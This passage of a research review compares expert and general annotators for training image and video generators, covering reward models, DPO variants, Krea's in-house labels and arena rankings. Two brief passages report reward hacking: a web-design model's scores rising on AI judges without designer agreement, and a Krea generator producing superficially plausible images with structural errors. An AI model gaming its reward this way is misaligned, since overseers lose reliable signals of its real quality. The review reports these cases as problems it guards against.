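Suppose the copy predicts 0.3 at one point in the image from the content and merits, and 0.1 from the faults. The winner is then 0.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The final generator receives only the content description. A loss based on DPO trains it to make predictions closer to the winner and further from the loser than the starting model's. Users can then get the merits without naming them.

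In the original version of this loss, the push away from the loser grows stronger as the generator moves away from it, and can overwhelm the pull towards the winner. Meng and colleagues fixed this by making the push and the pull equally strong.

Ten people aged 20 to 30, all trained in or studying art or design, judged images generated from 150 prompts for oil paintings. They chose the new version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) over one tuned with DPO in 63.5% of comparisons. Both versions had also gone through an extra stage of training to avoid bad images. For FLUX, they chose the new version in 84.1% of comparisons.

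These judges compared the images separately on each of the seven branches of the experts' criteria, which gave an advantage to a generator trained on those criteria. They did not say which image they preferred overall, and no ordinary users judged the images. Training on the criteria may have improved the paintings for everyone, or mainly for people who had learned to look for the same things.

The two FLUX versions had the same average PickScore, 0.2113, and almost identical scores from three other general reward models, HPS v2, ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetic. The art-trained judges, however, strongly preferred one version. A developer who relied on the reward models would have concluded that the criteria made no difference. The criteria might indeed make no difference to users, but only a test with users could show whether they do.

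Meng and colleagues also tested how detailed the feedback needed to be, using the AI agent's count of faults in SDXL's images:

| Feedback used in training | Average faults per image |
|---|---|
| None | 5.84 |
| One score averaged over the seven branches | 5.84 |
| A good-or-bad label for each branch | 5.27 |
| Full list of merits and faults | 5.18 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the seven simple labels, so the 246 pairs added little by this measure. The version trained on a single score hardly differed from untuned SDXL on any measure, which suggests its training may not have worked. The same AI agent labelled the training paintings and counted the faults, so a generator that learned the agent's mistakes would also score well.

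### Expert labels for video

*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected far more specialist labels, but for video. Four generators each made one video for each of about 20,000 prompts. Aesthetics experts compared the videos on colour and lighting, physical plausibility and sharpness, and camera work, then picked the best and worst for each prompt. This produced about 19,000 training pairs and a separate benchmark of about 2,500. The paper thanks six experts, four of them at fine-arts academies. If those six did all the labelling, they judged an average of more than 3,000 groups of four videos each.

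The resulting reward model, AesRM, predicted the experts' choices much better than earlier models did, but its results on general preferences were mixed. Its stronger version, which writes out its reasoning, agreed with the experts on 69.4% of their benchmark, compared with 52.9% for VideoAlign, a model trained to judge general video quality. On a benchmark of general preferences about visual quality, VideoAlign scored 75.3% and AesRM 59.7%. AesRM did better on another general benchmark, scoring 68.9% to VideoAlign's 61.2%.

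Each model did best on the benchmark that its own team had built, with its own videos and definition of quality. This could explain the reversal, as could a difference between experts' and other people's tastes.

The next experiment comes closest to the missing comparison. Han and colleagues tuned the video generator Wan2.2 separately with AesRM and with three reward models trained on other data. Each time, they gave more weight during training to videos with higher rewards. They also trained a version on the videos without using rewards. UniRM, a general reward model not used in the tuning, then scored the results.

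| Version of Wan2.2 | UniRM score |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.817 |
| Trained on the videos without a reward | 2.892 |
| Best version with another reward model | 2.892 |
| Tuned with AesRM | 2.911 |

Training on the videos without any reward achieved about 80% of AesRM's total gain. None of the three other reward models increased this gain, and two slightly reduced it. The choice of training videos therefore mattered much more than whose taste the reward represented. Even the remaining fifth of AesRM's gain may not come entirely from the experts' labels, because the four reward models also differed in design.

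Aesthetics experts also judged the tuned generator, using a sample of 1,200 videos from the benchmark. They saw an improvement over the original model in about 45% of cases, and attributed three-quarters of the improvements to aesthetics and composition. But they did not compare the AesRM version with the one trained without a reward, or with those tuned on other reward models. The training also drew on the experts' benchmark, so they may have been judging prompts that the generator was trained on. A panel of ordinary viewers comparing the versions would be a good next step.

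### Detailed feedback can make a reward model worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detailed feedback is more useful than a simple overall rating, as a developer might expect if specialists' main advantage is that they can explain what is wrong with a picture. The detailed feedback in the study came from AI models rather than specialists.

The experiments used about 5,000 images. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 according to how satisfied they were with it for a purpose such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation. One reward model learned directly from the average ratings. Others first learned to predict up to 12 specific qualities, such as whether an image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined these predictions into an overall score.

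The simple model predicted people's ratings of new images better and was cheaper, assuming that each quality costs as much to label as an overall rating. This assumption probably overstated the cost of detailed feedback. When people later compared images, an overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while the eight judgements about image quality took 186 seconds in total. That is about three and a half times as long, rather than the eight times that the assumption implies.

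Collins and colleagues used the simple reward model and the most detailed one to select from a set of generated images, rather than to tune a generator, and asked people to compare the selections. People preferred the simple model's selection 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure 49.5% of the time. The advantage in predicting ratings therefore did not lead to visibly better images. People were unsure least often when asked which image was more distorted (31%), and much more often when asked which was more captivating (63%).

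A second experiment suggests that detailed feedback helps when it covers the qualities that determine whether an image is good. The researchers invented a rule for labelling an image good or bad based on three qualities: whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three qualities did better than one that learned only the final label. Adding more qualities made little difference, but a model that learned only irrelevant qualities did much worse.

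A specialist's explanation is useful for training only if it covers what the intended users care about. A designer might carefully describe the letter spacing on a birthday card, while the person who asked for the card mostly wants the dog on it to look like their own. Researchers could easily check for this before collecting thousands of detailed labels by asking users which of the designer's criteria affected their choice.

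### Specialists as authors and gatekeepers

Specialists can also shape training without labelling every image. The painting experts wrote criteria once, and an AI agent applied them thousands of times. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) keeps designers as labellers but first removes obviously bad app screens automatically, so designers can spend their time on subtler differences between plausible screens.

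Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave designers a different job, which was to decide what a reward could measure. Their model writes code for web pages, so many aspects of design are easy to check automatically, such as whether text stands out from its background. A panel of three to five senior designers compared pairs of pages without knowing which system had made them. Their choices never entered the reward directly. Instead, an automatic measure had to pass four tests before it could be used:

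- It agreed with the designers on at least 85% of the pairs where it showed a clear difference.
- It fell when the researchers deliberately damaged the relevant part of a page and recovered after a repair, in at least 90% of cases.
- It favoured a page built to cheat the measure over one that designers preferred at most 20% of the time.
- It gave the same answer at least 90% of the time when repeated under slightly different conditions.

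Seven of the 16 measures computed from the page passed, including those for contrast, consistent spacing and clear visual hierarchy. The measures of alignment and restrained colour use failed. Six of the ten kinds of judgement by AI models also passed.

The researchers had only 240 pairs with designers' choices. Having five designers judge each pair at TASTE's rate would cost about $720, though web pages might take longer to judge than posters. With so few pairs, a measure with true agreement of 85% could easily score four or five points higher or lower, so some of the borderline results may be due to chance.

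Designers also helped guard against reward hacking. If the AI judges' scores kept rising on some type of task while scores from designers or a separate AI judge did not, the system set that task aside for review. This check requires only occasional judgements from designers, and an image developer could do the same.

In blind comparisons, designers preferred the trained model's pages to the original model's 60.0% of the time (95% interval 55.1% to 64.7%). They also preferred them 56.9% of the time to pages from a control model, whose training included DPO directly on designers' choices. The chance to revise explains this second difference better than the use of designers as gatekeepers rather than labellers. The trained model could inspect and revise its pages before submitting them, while the control had learned to write each page in one go. Without those tools, the two models scored almost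 the same on the researchers' automatic measure of taste (0.654 and 0.653). Designers also set the standard for the reward, so their preference for the trained model is weak evidence of what visitors to a website would like.

The pages also became slightly less distinctive after training, falling from 0.47 to 0.454 on the researchers' measure. An untrained model with an automatically improved prompt reached 0.532. Measures of originality could not pass the first test, because an unusual page may be better or worse than a conventional one. Requiring agreement among designers therefore kept originality out of most of the reward.

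Choubey and colleagues suggest judging such measures by whether a page follows the style the user asked for, rather than by whether designers agree that it looks better. Developers of image models could similarly ask annotators whether a picture has the blur or gloom that the prompt requested. Designers and users could probably both answer that, whether or not they liked the picture.

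## What developers of image models have done

Researchers still lack a controlled comparison of general and specialist annotators, so companies that build image generators have had to choose annotators without one. Krea, which makes image software for designers and other creative people, has argued publicly that the choice matters, and it tunes its generators on the taste of people inside the project. Other developers, including Microsoft, advertise their models' rank in public votes. These choices are weak evidence about annotators, because companies also change their training images, methods and model sizes between releases, and they want to win customers.

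### Krea's case against a global taste

In July 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator that anyone can download. Krea argued that developers had concentrated on measurable skills, such as drawing hands with five fingers or rendering text properly, and had neglected how their pictures looked. It wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bright, soft images. It partly blamed this look on the LAION-Aesthetics scorer, which it said favoured pictures of women and blurry backgrounds.

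Krea treats correctness and taste differently. Large and varied data help with lettering, anatomy, structure and fit to the prompt, because these have right answers. Taste doesn't, and Krea calls mixing different people's tastes "almost adversarial". In its example, one user loves fashion photography and another minimalist drawings. A developer could easily please either one alone, but a model tuned on both people's choices would satisfy neither.

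Krea's claim about correctness fits most of the evidence from professionals, who agree more on whether an image follows its prompt than on whether it looks good. Its claim about taste is only partly right, because pooling labels can also let one taste displace another instead of producing a compromise.

Krea tuned the generator in two stages. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, the company first trained it on fewer than a million images that matched Krea's own aesthetic standards, including some from its earlier model, Krea 1. It then used TPO, a variant of preference optimisation, with labels it had collected internally. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that the team had found that public preference datasets encouraged symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions.

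Little information is available about who supplied the internal labels. ScriptByAI, a site about AI tools, says that the labellers understood the project's aesthetic goals. Black Forest Labs calls the generator "opinionated" in its announcement, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, but gives no details about the labellers. The effect of their labels is also hard to judge, because the generator had already learned the look Krea wanted from the hand-picked images. In the video experiment by Han and colleagues, training on well-chosen examples without any reward produced most of the gain.

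### Annotators who know the model

Krea built its next generator, Krea 2, from scratch and released it in 2026. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes two rounds of preference training. The first used a large number of synthetic pairs and a strategy similar to delta learning, in which the label comes from a known difference in strength between the models that made the two outputs. Most pairs included at least one image from the generator being trained. The second round, which the report calls calibration, used only human labels, all collected in house from people familiar with the model's "strengths, weaknesses, and quirks".

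The team ran into a problem with DPO that can arise no matter who supplies the labels. The DPO loss depends on how the probabilities of the two images change relative to each other. If training halves the probability of the preferred image and cuts that of the rejected one to a quarter, the ratio between them doubles and the loss falls, even though the generator has become less likely to make either image. This is harmless if both are worse than its usual output, but if an annotator has chosen between two very good images, training may push the generator away from both. Krea added a term to the loss to limit this effect and calls the resulting method STPO.

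A final stage of reinforcement learning used a method similar to GRPO with four rewards:

- The aesthetic reward came from an open vision-language model, which Krea tuned on the preference data.
- The prompt-following reward broke each prompt into requirements and checked the image against them.
- A separate reward covered the rendering of text.
- The defect reward came from a model trained to spot errors such as extra fingers and malformed limbs.

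Krea added the defect model because a generator tuned only for visual appeal and how well images matched the prompt had learned to make images that looked plausible at first glance but contained structural errors. General AI judges often missed these errors.

This design closely follows Krea's 2025 argument. A small group's taste shapes the aesthetic reward, while explicit checks handle most of the criteria that have a right answer. The separation may be incomplete, because Lee and colleagues don't say whether the preference-stage data used to train the aesthetic reward includes the synthetic pairs. If it does, the reward partly reflects whatever rule Krea used to label those pairs.

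Krea's annotators do not fit neatly into either the general or the specialist group. They qualify by knowing the model and what the company wants from it, rather than by having design training or studio experience. An engineer who has looked at thousands of Krea's test images might therefore qualify. Familiarity with the model probably helps annotators notice recurring faults, such as an odd texture in the shadows, but it could also make them so used to a quirk that they stop seeing it.

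Lee and colleagues do not report how many people labelled images, how many pairs they judged, how often they agreed or whether any had visual training. They also did not tune a second copy of Krea 2 on labels from users or outside designers. Their report therefore shows that a company can build a competitive generator with in-house labels, but not that those labels were better than the alternatives.

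Krea's aim has also changed since 2025. FLUX.1 Krea was meant to have one distinctive look, whereas Krea describes Krea 2 on its product page as "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". Yet in *Training Krea 2*, a talk at an engineering conference, Lee (2026) described preference training as the stage where the team becomes more opinionated. The two statements are compatible if the team's opinion is that a generator should be able to produce many styles.

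Choosing the right annotators does not guarantee variety in a model's images. Krea also trains a language model that expands a user's short prompt into a detailed one before the generator sees it. When rewards for image quality dominated, this language model tended to settle on a single safe style. Krea added a reward for differences between the images made from one prompt. When the team gave that reward too little weight, the variety quickly disappeared.

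### How a public ranking works

People outside a company can judge its generator in an arena, where they see two images for the same prompt without knowing which models made them, and pick one. Arenas usually report the results as Elo ratings, named after the inventor of a rating system for chess. If two generators have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Two generators with equal ratings are each expected to win half of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 points. A rating describes a generator's success with a particular group of voters and set of prompts, both of which can change.

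Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has changed who votes in its image arena. The arena launched with more than 45,000 human preferences. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an early account of the site, describes the judges as members of the general public, who chose the image that better reflected the prompt. As late as June 2026, the company's *Text to Image Leaderboard* described its rankings as based on blind votes by users. By November, its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* attributed the votes to "validated private evaluators", whom the company screens in advance. The methodology does not explain what the screening tests, so the evaluators could be careful members of the public, trained designers or a mixture.

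The ratings changed a good deal over the same period. The table compares the June and late September ratings of the five models that led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in June.

| Generator | June 2026 | September 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 1339 | 1171 | 168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1265 | 1105 | 160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1265 | 1020 | 245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1255 | 1124 | 131 |
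| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 1230 | 993 | 237 |

Every rating fell because the new scale fixes FLUX.2-dev at 1000, but that change would have lowered them all equally. HiDream's model was level with GPT Image 1.5 in June but 85 points behind by September, which implies losing 62% of direct comparisons. Different voters may have caused part of this shift, and changes in the prompts or the statistics could also have contributed. HiDream's and Nvidia's models were both new in June, so their ratings were less settled.

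The company's instructions and prompts also affect what a vote means. Evaluators see short hints about what each prompt is meant to test, and must look at both images for a minimum time. The prompts, all in English, cover ten uses, from advertising to app design, and nine capabilities, including reasoning, text, layout, physics and anatomy. Neither beauty nor originality is among the capabilities, although lighting and materials are related, and each prompt also has a style label. Artificial Analysis based the list partly on its work with leading AI companies on the capabilities they are pursuing. It says it accepts no payment for listing a model or for favourable results.

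Each month the company also retires some prompts. It flags a prompt if the higher-rated generator in each pairing wins no more often than chance. This removes prompts on which all generators do equally well, but it could also remove those on which people's tastes differ. Suppose half the evaluators prefer a sleek portrait from a highly rated generator and half prefer a grainy one from a lower-rated rival. The higher-rated generator then wins only half the time, so the prompt looks uninformative. Over time, this rule should make results on the remaining prompts match the existing ranking more closely.

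Arena, the other main site, still relies on votes from visitors. It had collected nearly 5.4 million votes on 70 image generators by early June (Arena, 2026). IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, notes that the votes reflect subjective preferences and that generators whose scores differ by less than the margin of error should count as tied.

### Why rankings favour general taste

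A high rank is good publicity. Microsoft AI put the Arena ranks of two image generators in the headlines of their announcements, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) and, less than three months later, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The later model scored 79 points higher than its predecessor, enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons between them. Its largest reported gain, 91 points, was in rendering text, so a model can improve its rank without adopting a more popular style.

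Where taste decides the vote, a developer who wants a higher rank has a reason to please the largest group of voters. Suppose designers make up 5% of voters, and both designers and other voters choose a generator over its rival 50% of the time. If a change in style persuaded designers to choose it every time, its overall win rate would rise to 52.5%, a gain of about 17 Elo points. A change that didn't affect designers' choices but raised the rate among everyone else to 53% would add about 20 points.

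Developers can also train directly on Arena votes, as Ban and colleagues did. This is sensible if their customers resemble Arena's visitors, but less so if their customers are, for example, fashion photographers.

Krea cites public rankings even though it rejects training on a global taste. Lee and colleagues place Krea 2 among the top ten generators on Artificial Analysis's list and second among those from independent labs. In its code repository, Krea claims first place among independent labs on the same site.

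### Did a chosen aesthetic cost Krea votes?

If most people dislike a distinctive style, Krea's generators should do worse with the public than similar models tuned on broader tastes. The September list from Artificial Analysis is a rough test of this.

| Generator | Released | Rating | Rank out of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1195 | 1 |
| FLUX.2 flex | November 2025 | 1027 | 22 |
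| Krea 2 Large | May 2026 | 1026 | 24 |
| Krea 2 Medium | May 2026 | 1013 | 34 |
| FLUX1.1 pro | October 2024 | 890 | 103 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | July 2025 | 844 | 127 |
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 841 | 129 |
| Krea 1 | June 2025 | 819 | 138 |

FLUX.1 Krea and FLUX.1-dev are practically tied. Each rating has a margin of error of seven to nine points, and a three-point gap would mean winning 50.4% of comparisons. Krea's style therefore seems to have had little net effect on votes. However, Black Forest Labs supplied a specialised base model for the project, so the two generators may have differed in quality before Krea's tuning. That difference could have hidden a gain or loss from Krea's unusual style.

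The September ratings do not support all the claims Black Forest Labs made at the launch. The company said that FLUX.1 Krea matched FLUX1.1 pro in tests of human preference and outperformed earlier open models. By the September ratings, FLUX1.1 pro would win about 57% of comparisons with Krea, and three open models from earlier in 2025, Infinity 8B and two versions of HiDream-I1, rank above it. The company did not say who judged its tests or which prompts they used. They may have focused on realistic photographs, where Krea's tuning was meant to help. Black Forest Labs also sells commercial licences for the model, so it had reason to report the most flattering comparison.

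Krea 2's ranking is easier to reconcile with the company's claims. Of the 23 generators ranked above Krea 2 Large in September, 14 were released in June 2026 or later, and without them it would be tenth. Only one of the 23, FLUX.2 flex, comes from a developer comparable to Krea. It leads Krea 2 Large by one point, so the top two independent labs are statistically indistinguishable.

Krea 2 is still well behind the leading models. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst would win about 73% of comparisons with Krea 2 Large. The gap may have causes other than style, since OpenAI presumably had far more money and computing power, and its model costs about three and a half times as much per image.

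Visitors to Arena seem to like Krea's models less. In early June, Arena ranked two of them 33rd and 42nd out of 70, with the better one 264 points behind the leader. Krea's models don't seem to do better on artistic prompts, as one would expect if its taste appealed particularly to people who want art. In late November, Arena (2026) put Krea 2 Turbo 283 points behind the leader in the art category, which implies losing about 84% of comparisons with the leader. The comparison with June is loose because Turbo is a fast version that takes only eight denoising steps and the leader had changed. Turbo cost about a cent per image, and no generator with a known price scored higher and cost less.

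These votes don't measure variety, which is what Krea 2 is mainly supposed to offer. Artificial Analysis generates only one image per prompt from each model, so its evaluators never see how much a model's output varies. For the prompt "burning skull", Lee's slide shows four very different pictures from Krea 2 above four similar orange skulls from OpenAI's model. He concedes that the large companies' models are excellent for someone who wants a particular poster or birthday card, but thinks a studio still looking for an idea needs variety.

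An arena can rank one image generator above another that would serve a user better. Suppose a user's liking for the images from generator X is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while generator Y is more reliable, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the user compares one image from each, Y wins about 69% of the time, so an arena would rank it higher. If the user makes four images with each generator and keeps the best, X wins about two times in three.

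Lee chose the skulls himself, so they do not show that Krea 2's best image out of four is usually better than a rival's. An arena could test this fairly cheaply by showing people sets of four and asking which set contains the picture they would keep.

Krea also has a financial interest in the answer. Perez and Rodriguez, in *A New Krea*, report that the company gained more than 20 million users and increased its revenue twentyfold in 14 months, before it had trained a foundation model. A small company cannot easily outspend OpenAI or Google on accuracy, so a distinctive style is a natural way to compete. Krea's argument could still be right, but it would be more convincing with a comparison that Krea had not designed to sell its own product.

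### Seedream and the view from professionals

ByteDance relies on reward models too. For Seedream 3.0, its April 2025 image generator, it used captions covering a range of aesthetic qualities and then a reward model built on a vision-language model. SeedEdit 3.0, a companion model for editing pictures, is trained with both the usual denoising loss and a second loss based on rewards (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Using a vision-language model as the basis for a reward model, as Krea also does, makes it harder to trace a generator's aesthetic biases to particular annotators, because the vision-language model has already been trained on vast numbers of captioned images before any preference labels are used, and may have biases of its own.

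Seedream's public ratings have risen unevenly. On Artificial Analysis's September list, version 3.0 had 959 points, 4.0 had 1028, 4.5 had 1023, the cheaper 5.0 Lite had 1009 and 5.0 Pro had 1079. In late November, Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's overall list in 11th place, as IT之家 reported, and it was ninth in the art category. These results reflect the choices of Arena's visitors and Artificial Analysis's evaluators, and designers might well rank the versions differently.

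Rebules (2026) reports in *Best AI Image Models 2026* that thirteen production professionals tested leading generators for Everypixel, a company that sells image services. They thought highly of GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work. The public also rated this model highly, as it had led Artificial Analysis's public ranking in June.

The professionals favoured different models for other stages of a project: FLUX.2 klein for quickly exploring ideas, FLUX.2 pro for detailed finishing, Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing and Nano Banana 2 for fast revisions. The highest-ranked version of FLUX.2 klein was only 79th on Artificial Analysis's list in September. The professionals could take its speed into account, whereas arena evaluators judge only the finished images, so the professionals did not necessarily like its pictures more than the public did.

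Rebules also says that people agree less about which image is better now that obvious failures are rarer, much as Hopkins and colleagues found for landing pages. But Everypixel benefits if customers decide they need several generators, and thirteen people are too few to show how professionals in general would vote.
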